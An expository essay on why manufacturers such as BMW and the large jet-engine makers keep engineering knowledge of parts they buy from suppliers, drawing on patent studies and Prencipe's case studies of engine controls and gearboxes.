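# Why firms keep knowledge of systems they no longer produce themselves

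## What does it mean for a firm to know more than it makes?

Makers of complicated products such as cars and aircraft engines buy a large share of the parts from other firms. According to Takeishi's *Knowledge Partitioning in the Inter-Firm Division of Labor*, a typical passenger car has more than 30,000 components, and suppliers do much of the work of developing them. In the mid-1990s the most successful Japanese carmakers designed and made as little as 30 per cent of the components in their cars, according to earlier research cited in *Is the Make-Buy Decision Process a Core Competence?* (Fine and Whitney, 1996). Yet many such firms still employ engineers who understand the parts they buy. Management scholars have debated since the 1990s why firms do this and how much of this knowledge a buyer needs.

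BMW, for example, bought an integrated brake system for recent cars from Continental, whose automotive business now trades as AUMOVIO. An integrated system combines several functions in one module. In AUMOVIO's MK C2, these are the master cylinder (which turns the push of the driver's foot into fluid pressure), the booster (which adds force to that push), anti-lock braking and electronic stability control (AUMOVIO, 2026).

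In October 2023 BMW noticed from monitoring cars on the road that a possible problem with these systems was becoming more common. BMW Group's *Integrated Brake (IB) Chronology* (2024), which the company filed with the American road-safety regulator, records what followed. BMW opened an engineering review and contacted the supplier. In November the supplier replied that something might have gone wrong in production, and early information suggested that this could disturb the signal to a sensor inside the module. In December BMW reviewed the supplier's production process. In January it compared the system with earlier and different power-assisted brakes, working out how each design fails and what the car then does. It decided on a recall on 5 February 2024. The first diagnosis was incomplete. In June BMW noticed warranty claims on cars outside the recall and put an additional team on the problem,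 and in August it widened the recall.

According to BMW of North America's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), a driver could lose some of the power assistance, and perhaps the anti-lock and stability functions, though the mechanical brakes would still stop the car. The company estimated that 1 per cent of the 278,275 possibly affected vehicles in the United States had the defect. Worldwide, more than 1.5 million vehicles were possibly affected (Grantham-Philips, 2024), and BMW cut its sales and earnings targets for the year partly because of the expense. AUMOVIO has since agreed to pay 350 million euros to settle the legal proceedings, and BMW will keep buying the MK C2 until the mid-2030s.

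BMW does not make these brakes and has just agreed to buy them for roughly another decade. It doesn't say how many engineers took part in the review, but comparing how different brakes fail takes people who know brakes. BMW also develops some of the related technology itself. In an electric car, the drive motors do part of the braking and recover energy as they do so, which ties the brakes to the drivetrain. BMW Group did all the development of the control unit that computes the driving dynamics of its new generation of electric cars itself, and credits its engineers' long experience in the field.

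A firm that keeps experts on the parts it buys has to pay them even in years when nothing goes wrong, and the familiar account of the make-or-buy decision has no obvious place for them. In that account, a firm buys a part because a specialist can make it better or more cheaply. The specialist spreads the cost of its expertise over many customers, and the buyer avoids the fixed cost of maintaining its own. The buyer gives up the knowledge along with the work. If it keeps its own experts, it pays for the same expertise twice, in salaries and in the price of the part. Some managers have been glad to give up the knowledge. In 1995 the chief executive of Varian Associates, an American technology company, said with pride, "We are totally dependent on our suppliers," a remark that Fine and Whitney quote at the head of their paper.

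### Dividing the work and dividing the knowledge

A firm's production boundary separates what it makes itself from what it buys. Its knowledge boundary separates the technologies it understands in-house from those it leaves to others. The two boundaries can differ, although the familiar account treats them as one. For example, a restaurant may buy its bread from a bakery but have a chef who bakes well. Bread is outside the restaurant's production boundary, but baking is inside its knowledge boundary, so when a bad batch arrives, the chef can tell the baker what went wrong.

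In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) use the case of aircraft-engine control systems to argue that outsourcing production is a separate decision from outsourcing technological knowledge. If they are right, what a firm makes is a poor guide to what it knows.

Takeishi draws the same distinction at the level of a single development project. In 1989, Eric von Hippel, a scholar of innovation, wrote about task partitioning, which is how a firm splits a project into tasks and divides them among people or firms. The way a project is split matters because people solving connected problems have to talk to each other, which takes time and effort when they work on different tasks, and more when they work for different companies. Takeishi adds knowledge partitioning, or who knows how to do each task, regardless of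 who does it. For example, a carmaker that gives half of a project to a supplier still has to decide whether its own engineers should continue to understand that half.

Tasks and knowledge are harder to separate in practice than in theory, because engineers learn much of what they know by doing the work. Takeishi concedes that the two tend to go together. A firm that outsources a task therefore has to spend money or effort to keep the knowledge.

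### Knowing the part and knowing how it fits

"Knowledge of a part" covers two kinds of knowledge, which different people can hold. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, explain them with a room fan, which has a blade, a motor, a guard, a control system and a housing. Component knowledge means knowing the basic design idea behind each of these and how a particular part puts it into practice. For example, it includes knowing that an electric motor can turn the blade and how this motor does it. Architectural knowledge means knowing how the components fit and work together in the whole fan.

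A firm can be expert in every part of a product and still get the product wrong if it doesn't understand how the parts work together. For example, a maker of large ceiling fans that tries to build a small portable one already knows about blades and motors. But in the portable fan everything is smaller and the motor sits in the room beside the blade, so the maker has to learn again how motor size, blade dimensions and housing weight affect one another.

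Takeishi widens component knowledge to include the part's cost and how the supplier manufactures it, and this wider sense is the useful one for a buyer. Henderson and Clark had in mind a product that a single organisation designs, engineers and manufactures, so they did not need to ask which firm should hold which kind of knowledge. The question arises once the fan maker buys its motors. The motor supplier will presumably know motors, but it is much less clear that anyone except the fan maker will know the fan as a whole.

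How much there is to know about how the parts fit together depends on the design. *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm* (Ulrich, 1995) gives the standard definitions and illustrates them with two cargo trailers. The first has a separate part for each function, with a box to keep the weather off, a bed to carry the load, a hitch, springs and wheels. If the maker can also change any of these parts in a useful way without changing its neighbours, the design is modular. The second trailer consists mainly of two shells with slots cut into them, and the strip of material between two slots acts as a spring. The shell that keeps the rain off the cargo also holds the cargo up, so nobody can redesign the roof without redesigning the suspension. This design is integral, which means that the parts share functions or that a change to one forces a change to another.

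A home stereo is modular, since speakers from one company will work with a CD player from another. An aeroplane is integral because, as Fine and Whitney point out, nobody could combine an off-the-shelf wing from one supplier with an off-the-shelf engine from another and expect the plane to fly. Most products fall somewhere between, and Ulrich notes that the classification can change with how closely one looks. A car radio, for example, does one job and barely affects the rest of the car, although many of the car's other parts depend on one another.

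BMW's brake module is a compact unit that a supplier can build, sell and replace as a whole, but it combines functions so closely that a loss of power assistance may also disable the anti-lock system. In an electric car, the motors also do some of the braking, and no brake supplier controls them.

Carmakers often buy modules like this as black-box parts, which means that the carmaker states its requirements and the supplier does the detailed design. The practice became widespread in Japan, and American and European carmakers later adopted it. The name is a little misleading because it refers only to who designs the part. The carmaker's engineers may understand the contents very well or hardly at all, and Takeishi stresses that carmakers differ in this.

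When suppliers make the parts of a product, someone still has to make the parts work together. A systems integrator is a firm that does this by designing the whole product and coordinating the suppliers. The main contractor on a house has a similar job. He may never lay a pipe or pull a cable, but he has to know that the bath is going directly above the kitchen lights. In Fine and Whitney's account of the engineering process, the firm starts from what the customer needs, splits the product into subsystems whose connections are as simple as it can make them, tells each supplier what its subsystem must do, and checks what the supplier delivers. A supplier may then split up its own subsystem in the same way. Where the technology does not allow a clean split, the people concerned have to design that piece of the product together.

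### Reasons for keeping the knowledge, and a reason to let it go

Scholars have offered five main reasons why a firm should keep understanding the parts it buys. First, the firm can coordinate its suppliers better, which is central to Brusoni and colleagues' explanation. Second, it can check their work, since a buyer has to write a competent specification and then establish that the delivered part meets it. Third, it can cope with technical change, because the technologies inside a product advance at different speeds and a new version of one part may disrupt the others unpredictably. Fourth, it can bargain better, since a buyer that relies wholly on its suppliers' engineering may lose negotiating power. Fifth, it can keep the option of making the part again, which Fine and Whitney suspect may otherwise be lost for good.

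These five reasons require engineers with different kinds of knowledge. Coordination depends on architectural knowledge. Bargaining requires people who know what a part costs and how a factory makes it, and they may not be the people who know how it behaves in the car. Returning to production demands the most, because the firm must be able to do the work as well as judge it. It is less clear what checking requires, since it is not obvious how well someone can judge a brake system without being able to design one. Fine and Whitney distinguish dependence on a supplier for capacity from dependence for knowledge partly to address this problem. A company that says it is keeping "the knowledge" in-house has therefore not specified which kind, and it may be paying for the wrong one.

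There is also a serious argument that most of this knowledge is a waste when a product is well designed, with standard interfaces between its parts. People can plug in a pair of speakers without understanding amplifiers, because the standard for the plug and the signal covers everything the two devices need to have in common. Likewise, a manufacturer that buys parts to such a standard can test them without knowing how they work. If the price is too high, it can go to another supplier, so it does not need detailed knowledge of the part to bargain. Technical changes inside a part do not affect the rest of the product. The option to return to production is worth little when several firms compete to sell the part. Fine and Whitney accept this argument for what they call commodities, more or less interchangeable items that many suppliers offer, and they observe that firms rarely make such items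 themselves. They also warn that in-house expertise can do harm when the skills a firm prizes become habits that stop it from adapting.

Much then depends on how many parts can be separated as easily as stereo speakers. Ulrich argues that no single architecture is best in all cases, though some design theorists have treated modular design as the ideal. He also notes that two connected parts nearly always affect each other to some extent, even if the design treats them as independent. A believer in standard interfaces could reply that this is a fault in the design. On that view, BMW needs brake engineers because its cars' brakes are closely tied to their motors and stability control, and a carmaker that divided its product more cleanly could manage with fewer of them.

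## Do large firms really master more technologies than they produce?

BMW's brake recall is a single case and weak evidence of how common such knowledge is. In the 1990s Pari Patel and Keith Pavitt of the University of Sussex, with their Swedish colleague Ove Granstrand, tried to measure it across several hundred of the world's largest companies by counting patents. They concluded in *Multi-technology corporations* (1997) that large companies spread their technological competence over a wider range of sectors than their production, and that this range was growing. Patel and Pavitt's 1995 working paper, *Technological Competencies in the World's Largest Firms*, gives the method and figures in detail.

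### How the researchers counted

The 440 companies in the working paper came from *Fortune* magazine's 1988 list of the world's largest, and each had received more than 50 American patents between 1981 and 1990. Because all the patents came from one country, every firm had faced the same patent office and rules. Patel and Pavitt grouped the office's roughly 100,000 narrow classes of invention into 34 technical fields, such as organic chemicals, semiconductors, and instruments and controls. They also assigned each company to one of 16 industries by its main product, so they could see how far a carmaker's inventions, for example, extended beyond vehicles.

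Nearly every large firm was active in many fields. Only 4 per cent had patents in ten or fewer of the 34 fields, while 44 per cent had patents in more than twenty. Less than a third of carmakers' patents were in transport technologies, while 45 per cent were in non-electrical machinery and 21 per cent in electrical technologies. Chemical companies' patents were more concentrated, but 17 per cent were still in machinery.

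The number of fields in which a firm counts as active depends heavily on how many patents are required. With a threshold of one patent in ten years, over 95 per cent of firms were active in more than ten fields. When Patel and Pavitt raised the threshold to ten patents, the proportion fell to just over 30 per cent. A single patent may be the work of one engineer who has since left, so the stricter count is probably a better guide to where a firm has a working team.

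Patel and Pavitt then measured how much each field mattered to a firm and how strong the firm was in it. They measured how much a field mattered by its share of the firm's own patents. They called a field "core" if its share was above 3 per cent, roughly what each field would get if the firm spread its patents evenly, and "niche" if it was below. To measure strength, they divided the firm's share of all patents in the field by its share of patents in all fields combined. A carmaker with 1 per cent of all patents but 4 per cent of those on engines would score 4 for engines. A score above 2 made a field "distinctive", and a score between 0.5 and 2 made it "background".

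Many fields were both core and background, meaning the firm put a good deal of effort into them without standing out. One carmaker that Patel and Pavitt profiled had ten such fields, which accounted for 64 per cent of its patents. An electrical company had eight, accounting for 47 per cent, and a chemical company had only one, accounting for 7 per cent.

The patent figures suggest that large firms keep up a moderate ability in many technologies alongside a strong one in a few. Granstrand and colleagues call this "distributed" competence, as opposed to "distinctive" competence. They were arguing against the idea of core competence, which C. K. Prahalad and Gary Hamel had popularized in 1990 and which many managers took as advice to concentrate on the few things their firm did best. On that advice, a carmaker that is only average at instruments should leave them to an instrument maker. Patel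 (1999), in *Measurement and Analysis of Technological Competencies of Large Firms*, gives two reasons why large firms keep a wider range: their products draw on many technologies, and a firm that changes its product has to coordinate the change with its production machinery and its suppliers.

### How much lies outside the core, and whether it is growing

Patel's report covers 463 firms with sales above one billion dollars. It defines "core" more narrowly, as the fields in which an industry's firms both patent heavily and have a strong advantage over other firms. Between 1991 and 1996, 42 per cent of the firms' patents fell outside their core fields, though the share varied widely between industries.

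| Industry | Core fields, according to Patel | Patents outside them, 1991–96 |
|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | Aerospace; general non-electrical machinery; power plants | 74% |
| Motor vehicles and parts | Vehicle engineering; general non-electrical industrial equipment; other transport equipment | 62% |
| Electrical and electronics | Telecommunications; semiconductors; electrical devices; computers; image and sound equipment | 35% |
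| Chemicals | Organic chemicals; agricultural chemicals; drugs and bioengineering | 31% |
| Pharmaceuticals | Organic chemicals; drugs and bioengineering | 18% |

Aircraft and cars, which use the widest variety of bought-in parts, rank near the top. But a patent can count as outside the core even if it covers something the firm makes, such as a sensor that a carmaker builds in its own factory. The motor industry group also includes parts makers, some of which make sensors to sell.

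Patel gives the share outside the core for only one period, and measures change by counting the fields in which a firm had five or more patents. Between 1980–85 and 1991–96, 48 per cent of the firms added at least two such fields, 17 per cent lost at least two, and the rest stayed about the same. The earlier working paper has a more mixed result for 1969–74 to 1985–90, when 234 firms widened their range and 185 narrowed it. Nearly all the Japanese firms widened theirs, but most American firms narrowed theirs. Patel and Pavitt warn against reading much into this difference. American firms were patenting at home, where a rise in the cost of a patent might have made them more selective, while Japanese firms were patenting abroad just as they caught up technologically.

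Some of the widening may also have come from more patenting, since a firm that files more patents will pass the threshold in more fields. In Patel's data, the number of fields a firm patented in was more closely related to growth in its share of patents than to growth in its sales or research spending. Computing also accounts for part of the change. Between the two periods in the working paper, the number of large firms with computing patents rose by 70, to 285, the biggest increase in any field. *The revolution within*, a later study of the world's largest companies, suggests that the spread of information technology and the widening of firms' patenting may be related. If so, part of the trend reflects a single technology that firms in most industries had to learn at about the same time.

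### Four positions between making everything and buying everything

Granstrand and colleagues also drew advice about outsourcing from this work, as Brusoni and Prencipe (2001) describe in *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks*. The management scholars Henry Chesbrough and David Teece had contrasted integrated companies, which keep research, design and manufacturing in-house, with "virtual" companies, which buy most of what they need. Granstrand and colleagues put four positions between these two, which they called exploratory research capability, applied research capability, systems integration capability and full design capability.

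A carmaker that buys its brakes could stop at any of these levels. With exploratory research, it might follow new braking methods before anyone plans to sell them. With applied research, it might try out a promising one for a future model. With systems integration, it could fit a supplier's brake to the rest of the car. With full design capability, it could design the brake itself and leave only the manufacturing to another firm.

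In Granstrand and colleagues' scheme, how much of its own research and engineering a firm should keep depends on how many independent outside sources of the technology there are and whether an innovation is autonomous or systemic. A longer-lasting tyre is autonomous because the carmaker can fit it without changing anything else. Braking with the drive motors is systemic because it requires changes to the brakes, the battery and the controls together. When sources are few and innovation is systemic, Granstrand and colleagues recommend keeping everything from exploratory research down to production engineering. In all other cases, they recommend keeping at least exploratory and applied research, so that the firm can follow outside developments and integrate what it buys.

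This is a strong claim, because taken literally it covers even a part that many suppliers sell and that never affects the parts around it. Patents cannot establish it, because they show that large firms do research in many fields, not what would happen to a firm that stopped. Patel's comparison of sales comes closest to a test. From the late 1980s to the early 1990s, the firms that widened their range of technologies gained 3.2 percentage points in their combined share of sales, and the firms that narrowed it lost 2.3 points. But a company in trouble often cuts its research, so the loss of sales may have come first. Across individual firms, a wider range was only weakly correlated with sales growth (0.18).

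The minimum may also be too high for at least one industry. Dosi, Hobday and colleagues (2002), in *The Economics of System Integration*, mostly agree with Granstrand and colleagues but treat telecommunications as a partial exception. Chip makers were building more of the integration into the components, so the broad knowledge of the firms that assembled the systems may have been losing importance.

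### What a patent shows about a buyer

Patel argues that an examiner who grants a patent has judged the applicant able to improve the technology. That is reasonable evidence of an ability to invent, but judging a supplier takes a different ability. An engineer can notice that a test is missing from a brake maker's report without inventing anything, so a firm could employ many such engineers and hold no brake patents.

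Patel and Pavitt accept that much of what a firm knows is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. But they argue that tacit and written knowledge go together, and that other measures, such as research spending and the opinions of technical peers, give similar results to patents. This is a fair defence of patents as a measure of a firm's research, but it is less convincing for the engineers who deal with suppliers, since their work may not count as research in any of these measures. Patel and Pavitt consider software the worst gap in their data, because firms often protected it by copyright instead of patents.

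Patents can also make a firm look better informed about its suppliers' products than it is. Patel and Pavitt describe the background competencies as mainly related to production, and nearly half of carmakers' patents concern machinery. Some of those patents must reflect knowledge of how to run a car factory, and a carmaker that has invented a better welding machine may still know very little about the brakes it buys.

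Firms also patent for reasons unrelated to their suppliers. Some build up patents to trade when a rival accuses them of infringement. Such a patent still needs an inventor, so it is evidence that the firm had the knowledge, but not that it kept the knowledge in order to deal with suppliers. Other firms may be preparing to enter a new business, and Granstrand and colleagues list new technology-related businesses among the results of a wide range of technologies. Such a firm knows the technology before it makes the product, and a count taken before then would wrongly include it among firms that know more than they make. According to *Managing Portfolio Risk in Strategic Technology Management*, a study of large research-performing firms, a broad set of technologies can also serve as a hedge against technical and commercial risks.

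### Matching patents to actual products

Patel and Pavitt also could not directly compare the number of technologies a firm knew with the number of products it made, because they assigned each company in the Sussex data to one main product group and did not count its products. Dosi, Grazzi and Moschella (2015), in *What do firms know?*, made that comparison for Italian exporters. They took American and European patents that the firms had applied for between 1996 and 2006, and customs records of their exports in 2006. They sorted both into one list of industrial categories, so that a patent on pumps and an exported pump would fall under the same heading.

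The result was the opposite of the Sussex one. About two-thirds of the firms had patents in a single category, whereas around 40 per cent exported products in ten or more. At most 100 of 2,826 firms had more technologies than products, judging by the table in Dosi, Grazzi and Moschella, who report that these were mostly a few large patent holders. On this evidence, the Sussex pattern does not extend to smaller firms.

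The two studies looked at very different companies, though. Patel and Pavitt left out any firm with 50 patents or fewer, while more than 40 per cent of the Italian firms had exactly one. A firm with one patent will almost inevitably seem to know only one technology, however much its engineers understand. The customs records may also overstate the range of products a firm makes, since they list its exports, which can include goods it bought from other firms. So the Italian figures are weak evidence that small firms know little about the parts they buy, and better evidence that few small firms do patentable research in many fields, which is unsurprising given what research costs. If Granstrand and colleagues' minimum requires such research on every bought-in technology, most small manufacturers presumably fall short of it.

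Counting categories also doesn't show whether a firm's technologies correspond to its products. Among Italian firms with a single export product, only about 18 per cent of the patents matched that product's category. Dosi, Grazzi and Moschella acknowledge that some of the mismatch may be noise from translating patents into product categories, but some of these firms may well have knowledge about products they do not make.

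Neither study recorded which parts each firm bought. Large companies clearly invent in many fields besides their main one, but researchers have to follow one bought-in part at a time to find out whether those fields include suppliers' technologies. Some have done this with patents on aircraft-engine controls and car emission controls.

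## Why did aero-engine makers keep knowledge of control systems they bought?

The control system of a jet engine regulates the flow of fuel and air so that the engine runs safely and efficiently in whatever conditions the aircraft meets. The Office of Fair Trading, then a British competition authority, put the system's share of the engine's cost at 15 to 30 per cent in its merger decision *Anticipated joint venture between Goodrich Corporation and Rolls-Royce plc* (2009). In the later twentieth century these controls changed from mechanical devices into computers. The engine makers had to decide how much of the new technology to learn and how much to leave to suppliers, and their choices are the main evidence for the claim by Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt that firms know more than they make.

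### From springs and levers to software

When a pilot pushes the throttle forward, the engine needs more fuel, but it can overheat or stall if fuel flow increases faster than airflow. Hydromechanical controls regulated the fuel with springs, levers, valves and fluid pressure. The BMW 801, a German piston engine of the Second World War, already had such a control.

Electronic controls arrived in stages. Analogue controls, which carry each setting as a varying electrical signal, were an improvement but suffered from electrical noise and poor reliability. Concorde's analogue system had full authority over its engines. Some digital controls had less authority. BAE Systems' *Electronic Engine Controls* explains that in these systems a mechanical linkage still connected the throttle to the engine, and the computer only fine-tuned the result.

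In full authority digital engine control, or FADEC, a computer has complete control of the engine and the throttle only sends it a signal. According to an executive at a control maker in Aviation Week's *Next Gen FADEC Systems Pursue Digital Advances*, the computer turns the throttle's position into commands to valves and actuators, which meter the fuel or move the vanes that guide air through the engine. It keeps correcting these commands as it reads pressures and temperatures. BAE Systems' *What is FADEC* says the system also has built-in redundancy in case something fails.

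A digital control system still needs pumps, a fuel-metering unit and actuators as well as a computer. The OFT treated these as four separate markets because a company that makes one cannot easily switch to making another. An engine maker that wants to understand the whole system therefore has to know about software and precision hydraulics.

### What the three companies bought and what they kept

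*Change, Coordination, and Capabilities* (Prencipe, 2004) sets out the case in detail, drawing heavily on Prencipe's joint work with Brusoni and Pavitt. It covers the three companies that held about 90 per cent of the world market for large turbofans, the type of jet engine on most airliners. Prencipe calls them Companies A, B and C for confidentiality, but *Corporate Governance, Innovation, and Competitive Performance in the Commercial Turbofan Industry* (Lazonick and Prencipe, 2002) names General Electric, Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce as the firms that effectively controlled the market.

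For the study of controls, Prencipe held 12 interviews of about three hours each with staff of one engine maker and four control suppliers, including the heads of their control divisions. He also used American patents granted to engine makers and suppliers between 1977 and 1996, which he sorted by engine part with help from two patent examiners and company engineers.

He interviewed nobody at the other two engine makers for this case, so his account of them is based on annual reports, trade journals, patents and what suppliers told him. One of his sample questions was also leading, as it was about whether a company did research on bought-in parts in order to be an "intelligent customer".

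Company A first made its own hydromechanical controls, then began to buy them once the technology had matured. When digital electronics arrived in the 1980s, it made the digital components in-house, but in 1996 it sold that business and became its customer. It kept the ability to design the control system's overall architecture, fit the components into the engine and follow developments in electronics. Company B had a control supplier inside its own industrial group throughout.

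Company C matters most for the argument because it always bought its controls from independent suppliers. It knew little about digital electronics when the change came. It took longer than its rivals to see where the technology was going, and it had trouble fitting the new controls to its engines. It chose to build up its own expertise in digital electronics and work with outside specialists rather than buy a control manufacturer. In 1990 it set up long-term partnerships with selected university departments, each for a defined field of research, and it eventually caught up.

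Company C's own teams worked out the requirements for the control system at every level. For hardware, its involvement might stop at the specifications, and suppliers did the design and manufacturing. But the company wrote the core software that governs the engine, and left suppliers to write the code that checks sensor signals, detects faults and exchanges data with the aircraft.

Prencipe says that Company C had not designed or made any component of the control system, but its engineers wrote the core program, which is arguably the most important part of a digital control. Some of their knowledge must have come from writing it. Company C is therefore a good example of a firm that understands hardware it does not make, but a weaker example of one that has stopped doing the work altogether.

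The company also varied its role between engines. It might only define requirements for one engine and then do most of the development for another, to avoid losing the ability. The people Prencipe spoke to knew this took time and money. One described handing over the detailed design as a business decision, but added that "we will maintain some capability and a fundamental understanding of whatever we put out."

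### Fast electronics and failing gearboxes

Brusoni and colleagues give two causes for this extra knowledge. The first is that the technologies inside a product advance at different rates. Brusoni and Prencipe give the example of laptops in 2001, which had plenty of computing power but batteries that barely lasted a transatlantic flight. When one technology advances faster than the others, somebody has to work out how to change the rest of the product to use it, and the supplier of a single part is badly placed to do that.

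As engine makers moved to digital controls, rapid improvements in electronics allowed the control system to take over more of the pilot's functions and affect more engine parts. A supplier might offer several designs, but choosing between them required someone who understood both the electronics and the engine. Company C lacked such people at first and started slowly, as the theory would predict. Its engineers later took an active part in the suppliers' development work because they needed to evaluate design options while the technology was still changing.

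Company C kept its knowledge of controls but did not start making them. Brusoni and Pavitt (2003), in *Problem solving and the co-ordination of innovative activities*, say that firms buy systems to cut costs and gain flexibility, and keep knowledge in-house so that they can introduce radical innovations. The result is loose coupling, in which suppliers specialise separately and a systems integrator knows enough to make their work fit together.

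The second cause is that the parts of a product affect one another in ways nobody can fully predict. Prencipe's best example of this is the external gearbox, which takes power from the engine's main shafts to drive accessories such as pumps. It should have been the safest engine part to leave to a supplier. Its technologies (lubrication and fluid mechanics) had been stable for twenty years, its interface with the engine was well understood, and specialists such as Fiat Avio designed and made it.

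In the early 1990s the engine makers launched much larger engines to provide the thrust the Boeing 777 needed. The engines' size caused problems that neither the makers nor their suppliers could manage under the usual division of work. In spring 1997 gearbox bearings in one of the new engines seized for lack of lubrication, and Cathay Pacific and Dragonair had to ground their Airbus A330s. In another, detectors found bearing debris in the gearbox, and the airline using it suspended its long twin-engine flights across the Atlantic until the engine maker had redesigned the part.

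These failures happened at Companies A and C. Company C had bought its gearbox under an ordinary contract. Company A had worked much more closely with its supplier, which shared the engine's risks and revenues and had its development team in the same place as Company A's. But both companies had sharply reduced their part in gearbox development, partly to save money, and had not invested in keeping the knowledge needed to fit the gearbox into the engine. Company C's technical director told Prencipe, "We kept outsourcing gearboxes, and we have lost the ability to integrate them!" Company B, which got its gearboxes from a supplier in its own group, did not have this problem.

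Company A's experience suggests that working closely with a supplier does not make up for a lack of in-house knowledge. The case is weaker evidence that knowledge is enough without production. Company B's group made its own gearboxes, so its success is at least as much evidence for making the part as for understanding it, and Prencipe concludes that vertical integration was the right arrangement here. Testing whether knowledge is enough would require a company that bought its gearboxes and kept up its knowledge of them, and none of the three did both. The link between lost knowledge and seized bearings also rests largely on one director's explanation and the researcher's interpretation, and bearings can run short of oil even in gearboxes that a firm designs itself.

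### Measuring breadth and depth

In an earlier study of the same controls, *Breadth and depth of technological capabilities in CoPS* (complex product systems), Prencipe (2000) used interviews and figures to measure the breadth and depth of engine makers' knowledge. Breadth is the range of technologies a firm covers, and depth is how much it knows about each one. The 2004 paper has patent figures relevant to both.

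To measure breadth, Prencipe used the same kind of ratio as Patel and Pavitt, but compared each company only with others in the engine industry. A score above 1 means the company specialises in the part.

| Part and period | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control systems, 1977–86 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| Control systems, 1987–96 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 1.08 |
| Gearboxes, 1977–86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.15 |
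| Gearboxes, 1987–96 | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.96 |

The most striking change is in Company C's score for controls, which rose from 0.62 to 1.08 although the company still bought them. This fits what the interviewees said about its effort to learn digital electronics. Company B's scores are harder to compare with the others because Prencipe credited an engine maker with the patents of any supplier under the same ownership.

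The other figures need more caution. Company A's score for controls fell, but interviews at the supplier it had sold confirmed that Company A still designed the system's architecture, so a falling score doesn't prove that a company has lost the knowledge. The gearbox scores differ little between the company whose gearbox worked and the two whose gearboxes failed. Company A's score rose in the years before its gearbox failed, so anyone who saw only these scores would have had little reason to expect trouble.

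To assess depth of knowledge, the head of engine controls at a large engine maker read the summaries of the control patents and sorted them into four groups. Two groups covered how components are arranged, one in the whole system and the other in a subsystem. The other two were "functional" patents, which described what a system does, and "physical" patents, which described what an item looks like. Prencipe then compared Company C with two suppliers, one that sold directly to engine makers and one further down the supply chain.

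Company C had the most patents on the architecture of the system, as one would expect of a systems integrator. But it also had physical patents and a larger number of functional ones, so its knowledge went beyond how the parts fitted together. One person, who worked for an engine maker, sorted all the patents, so the boundaries between the groups may reflect how engine makers see the work. Still, the result agrees with the interviewees, who said the company wanted to understand how the units behaved so that it could specify, assess and test them, but never tried to acquire the skills to design and build all the hardware and software.

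Prencipe concluded in 2000 that the technological and production boundaries of such firms do not overlap perfectly. The evidence supports this modest conclusion. Company C's knowledge of control systems went deeper than the architectural knowledge that advocates of standard interfaces would expect it to have, but fell well short of what it would have needed to produce them.

### Do the dates fit?

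Brusoni and colleagues also used their two causes to explain a change over time, but this part of their argument has held up less well. In their model of supplier networks, firms should be loosely coupled when only one cause is present and something close to vertically integrated when both are. So if engine makers and control suppliers became less tightly coupled, either the technologies should have begun to advance at more even rates or their effects on one another should have become easier to predict.

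Mukai (2014), in *Technological Change from Analog to Digital*, found that this account did not fit the history of engines and controls. Brusoni and colleagues had linked the looser coupling to the digitization of controls in the early 1980s and treated the years before as a hydromechanical era. But engine makers had gradually introduced analogue electronics and supervisory controls during that era, so there was no clean break between mechanical and electronic controls.

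Mukai also found that engines and controls took turns advancing. In the 1960s and 1970s, the engines advanced by sending a larger share of their air around the hot core, compressing the air more and running at higher turbine temperatures. In the 1980s, the engines changed little, while FADEC greatly increased the number of quantities the control system managed. In the 1990s, the engines moved ahead again. The two never settled into an even pace, so that cannot explain why the coupling loosened when it did.

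This is a good objection to the account of timing, but a much weaker one to the explanation of why engine makers need the knowledge. If engines and controls advance in turn, one is nearly always ahead of the other, and Brusoni and colleagues say a systems integrator has to manage exactly this imbalance. Mukai's history arguably suggests that the imbalance is more permanent than they thought. Because electronics arrived gradually, Company C also had years of warning, which makes its slow start harder to excuse.

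His conclusion may also depend on how he measures progress. Counting the quantities under control makes FADEC look like a great leap, but it may miss earlier improvements in how accurately or reliably systems controlled the same few quantities. Someone who measured reliability might find that advances in engines and controls overlapped more and alternated less.

### A later test in the same industry

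The original patent data end in 1996. *Cross-border innovation for global value chain orchestration* (Turkina, Van Assche and Mudambi, 2025) covers the industry from 2002 to 2014, using 829 links between companies and more than 280,000 patents. It compares five lead engine makers (the original three plus the French company Safran and CFM, its joint venture with General Electric) with the firms they worked with. The engine makers patented in a wider range of technologies than those firms, and the gap grew over the period.

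Relations with suppliers also became closer. At the start, each engine maker worked mostly with its own suppliers. By the end, many suppliers served several engine makers, and the number of partnerships in the data had risen from 15 to 135. Loose coupling in this industry still involved more than simple buying and selling. One industry specialist told the researchers that lead firms had to guide their suppliers and develop products with them.

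But Turkina and colleagues compared engine makers with their suppliers, whereas the original thesis compares what a firm knows with what it makes. A company that designs whole engines would probably patent more widely than a company that makes valves, even if it knew nothing about valves. They allowed for differences in size and research spending in part of their analysis, but they did not separate patents on bought-in parts from the rest. Their results are therefore consistent with the thesis but do not test its most distinctive claim, that firms keep knowledge of parts they buy.

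Neither study shows that the extra knowledge pays for itself. Prencipe says that the firms with these capabilities outperformed their competitors, but he does not weigh the cost of keeping the engineers against the problems they prevented. Sales are weak evidence because so many other things affect them. In January 2000 Rolls-Royce had 23 per cent of the engines in service on wide-body airliners and 27 per cent of those on order, while Pratt & Whitney had 45 per cent of those in service and 21 per cent of those on order. Lazonick and Prencipe attribute Rolls-Royce's position to the three-shaft layout of its engines, which made it easier to develop larger and smaller versions of one design. Knowledge of controls may have contributed, but it is impossible to tell from these figures.

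The thesis therefore holds up best in its central observation that at least one large engine maker bought its control hardware for decades, yet built up a deep understanding of it after suffering from the lack of it. The two causes are a reasonable explanation of why it did so, but they do not explain when engine makers and suppliers moved closer together or further apart. Two parts of one kind of engine are also a narrow base for advice to other industries.

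### Rolls-Royce and Goodrich

Some of the clearest evidence that an engine maker kept control engineers comes from a competition case. In 2008 Rolls-Royce and Goodrich, an American aerospace supplier, proposed a joint venture to design and make engine controls. Goodrich already supplied most of Rolls-Royce's controls, and Rolls-Royce accounted for at least 70 per cent of the electronic control and fuel pump sales of Goodrich's British business.

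Goodrich was to contribute to the new company a British business with sales of more than 70 million pounds a year. Rolls-Royce was to contribute mainly engineers, and the companies told the OFT that they could not attribute any particular revenue to the engineers' work. Rolls-Royce had been paying these control specialists while buying most of its controls from someone else, and they were valuable enough to be its main contribution.

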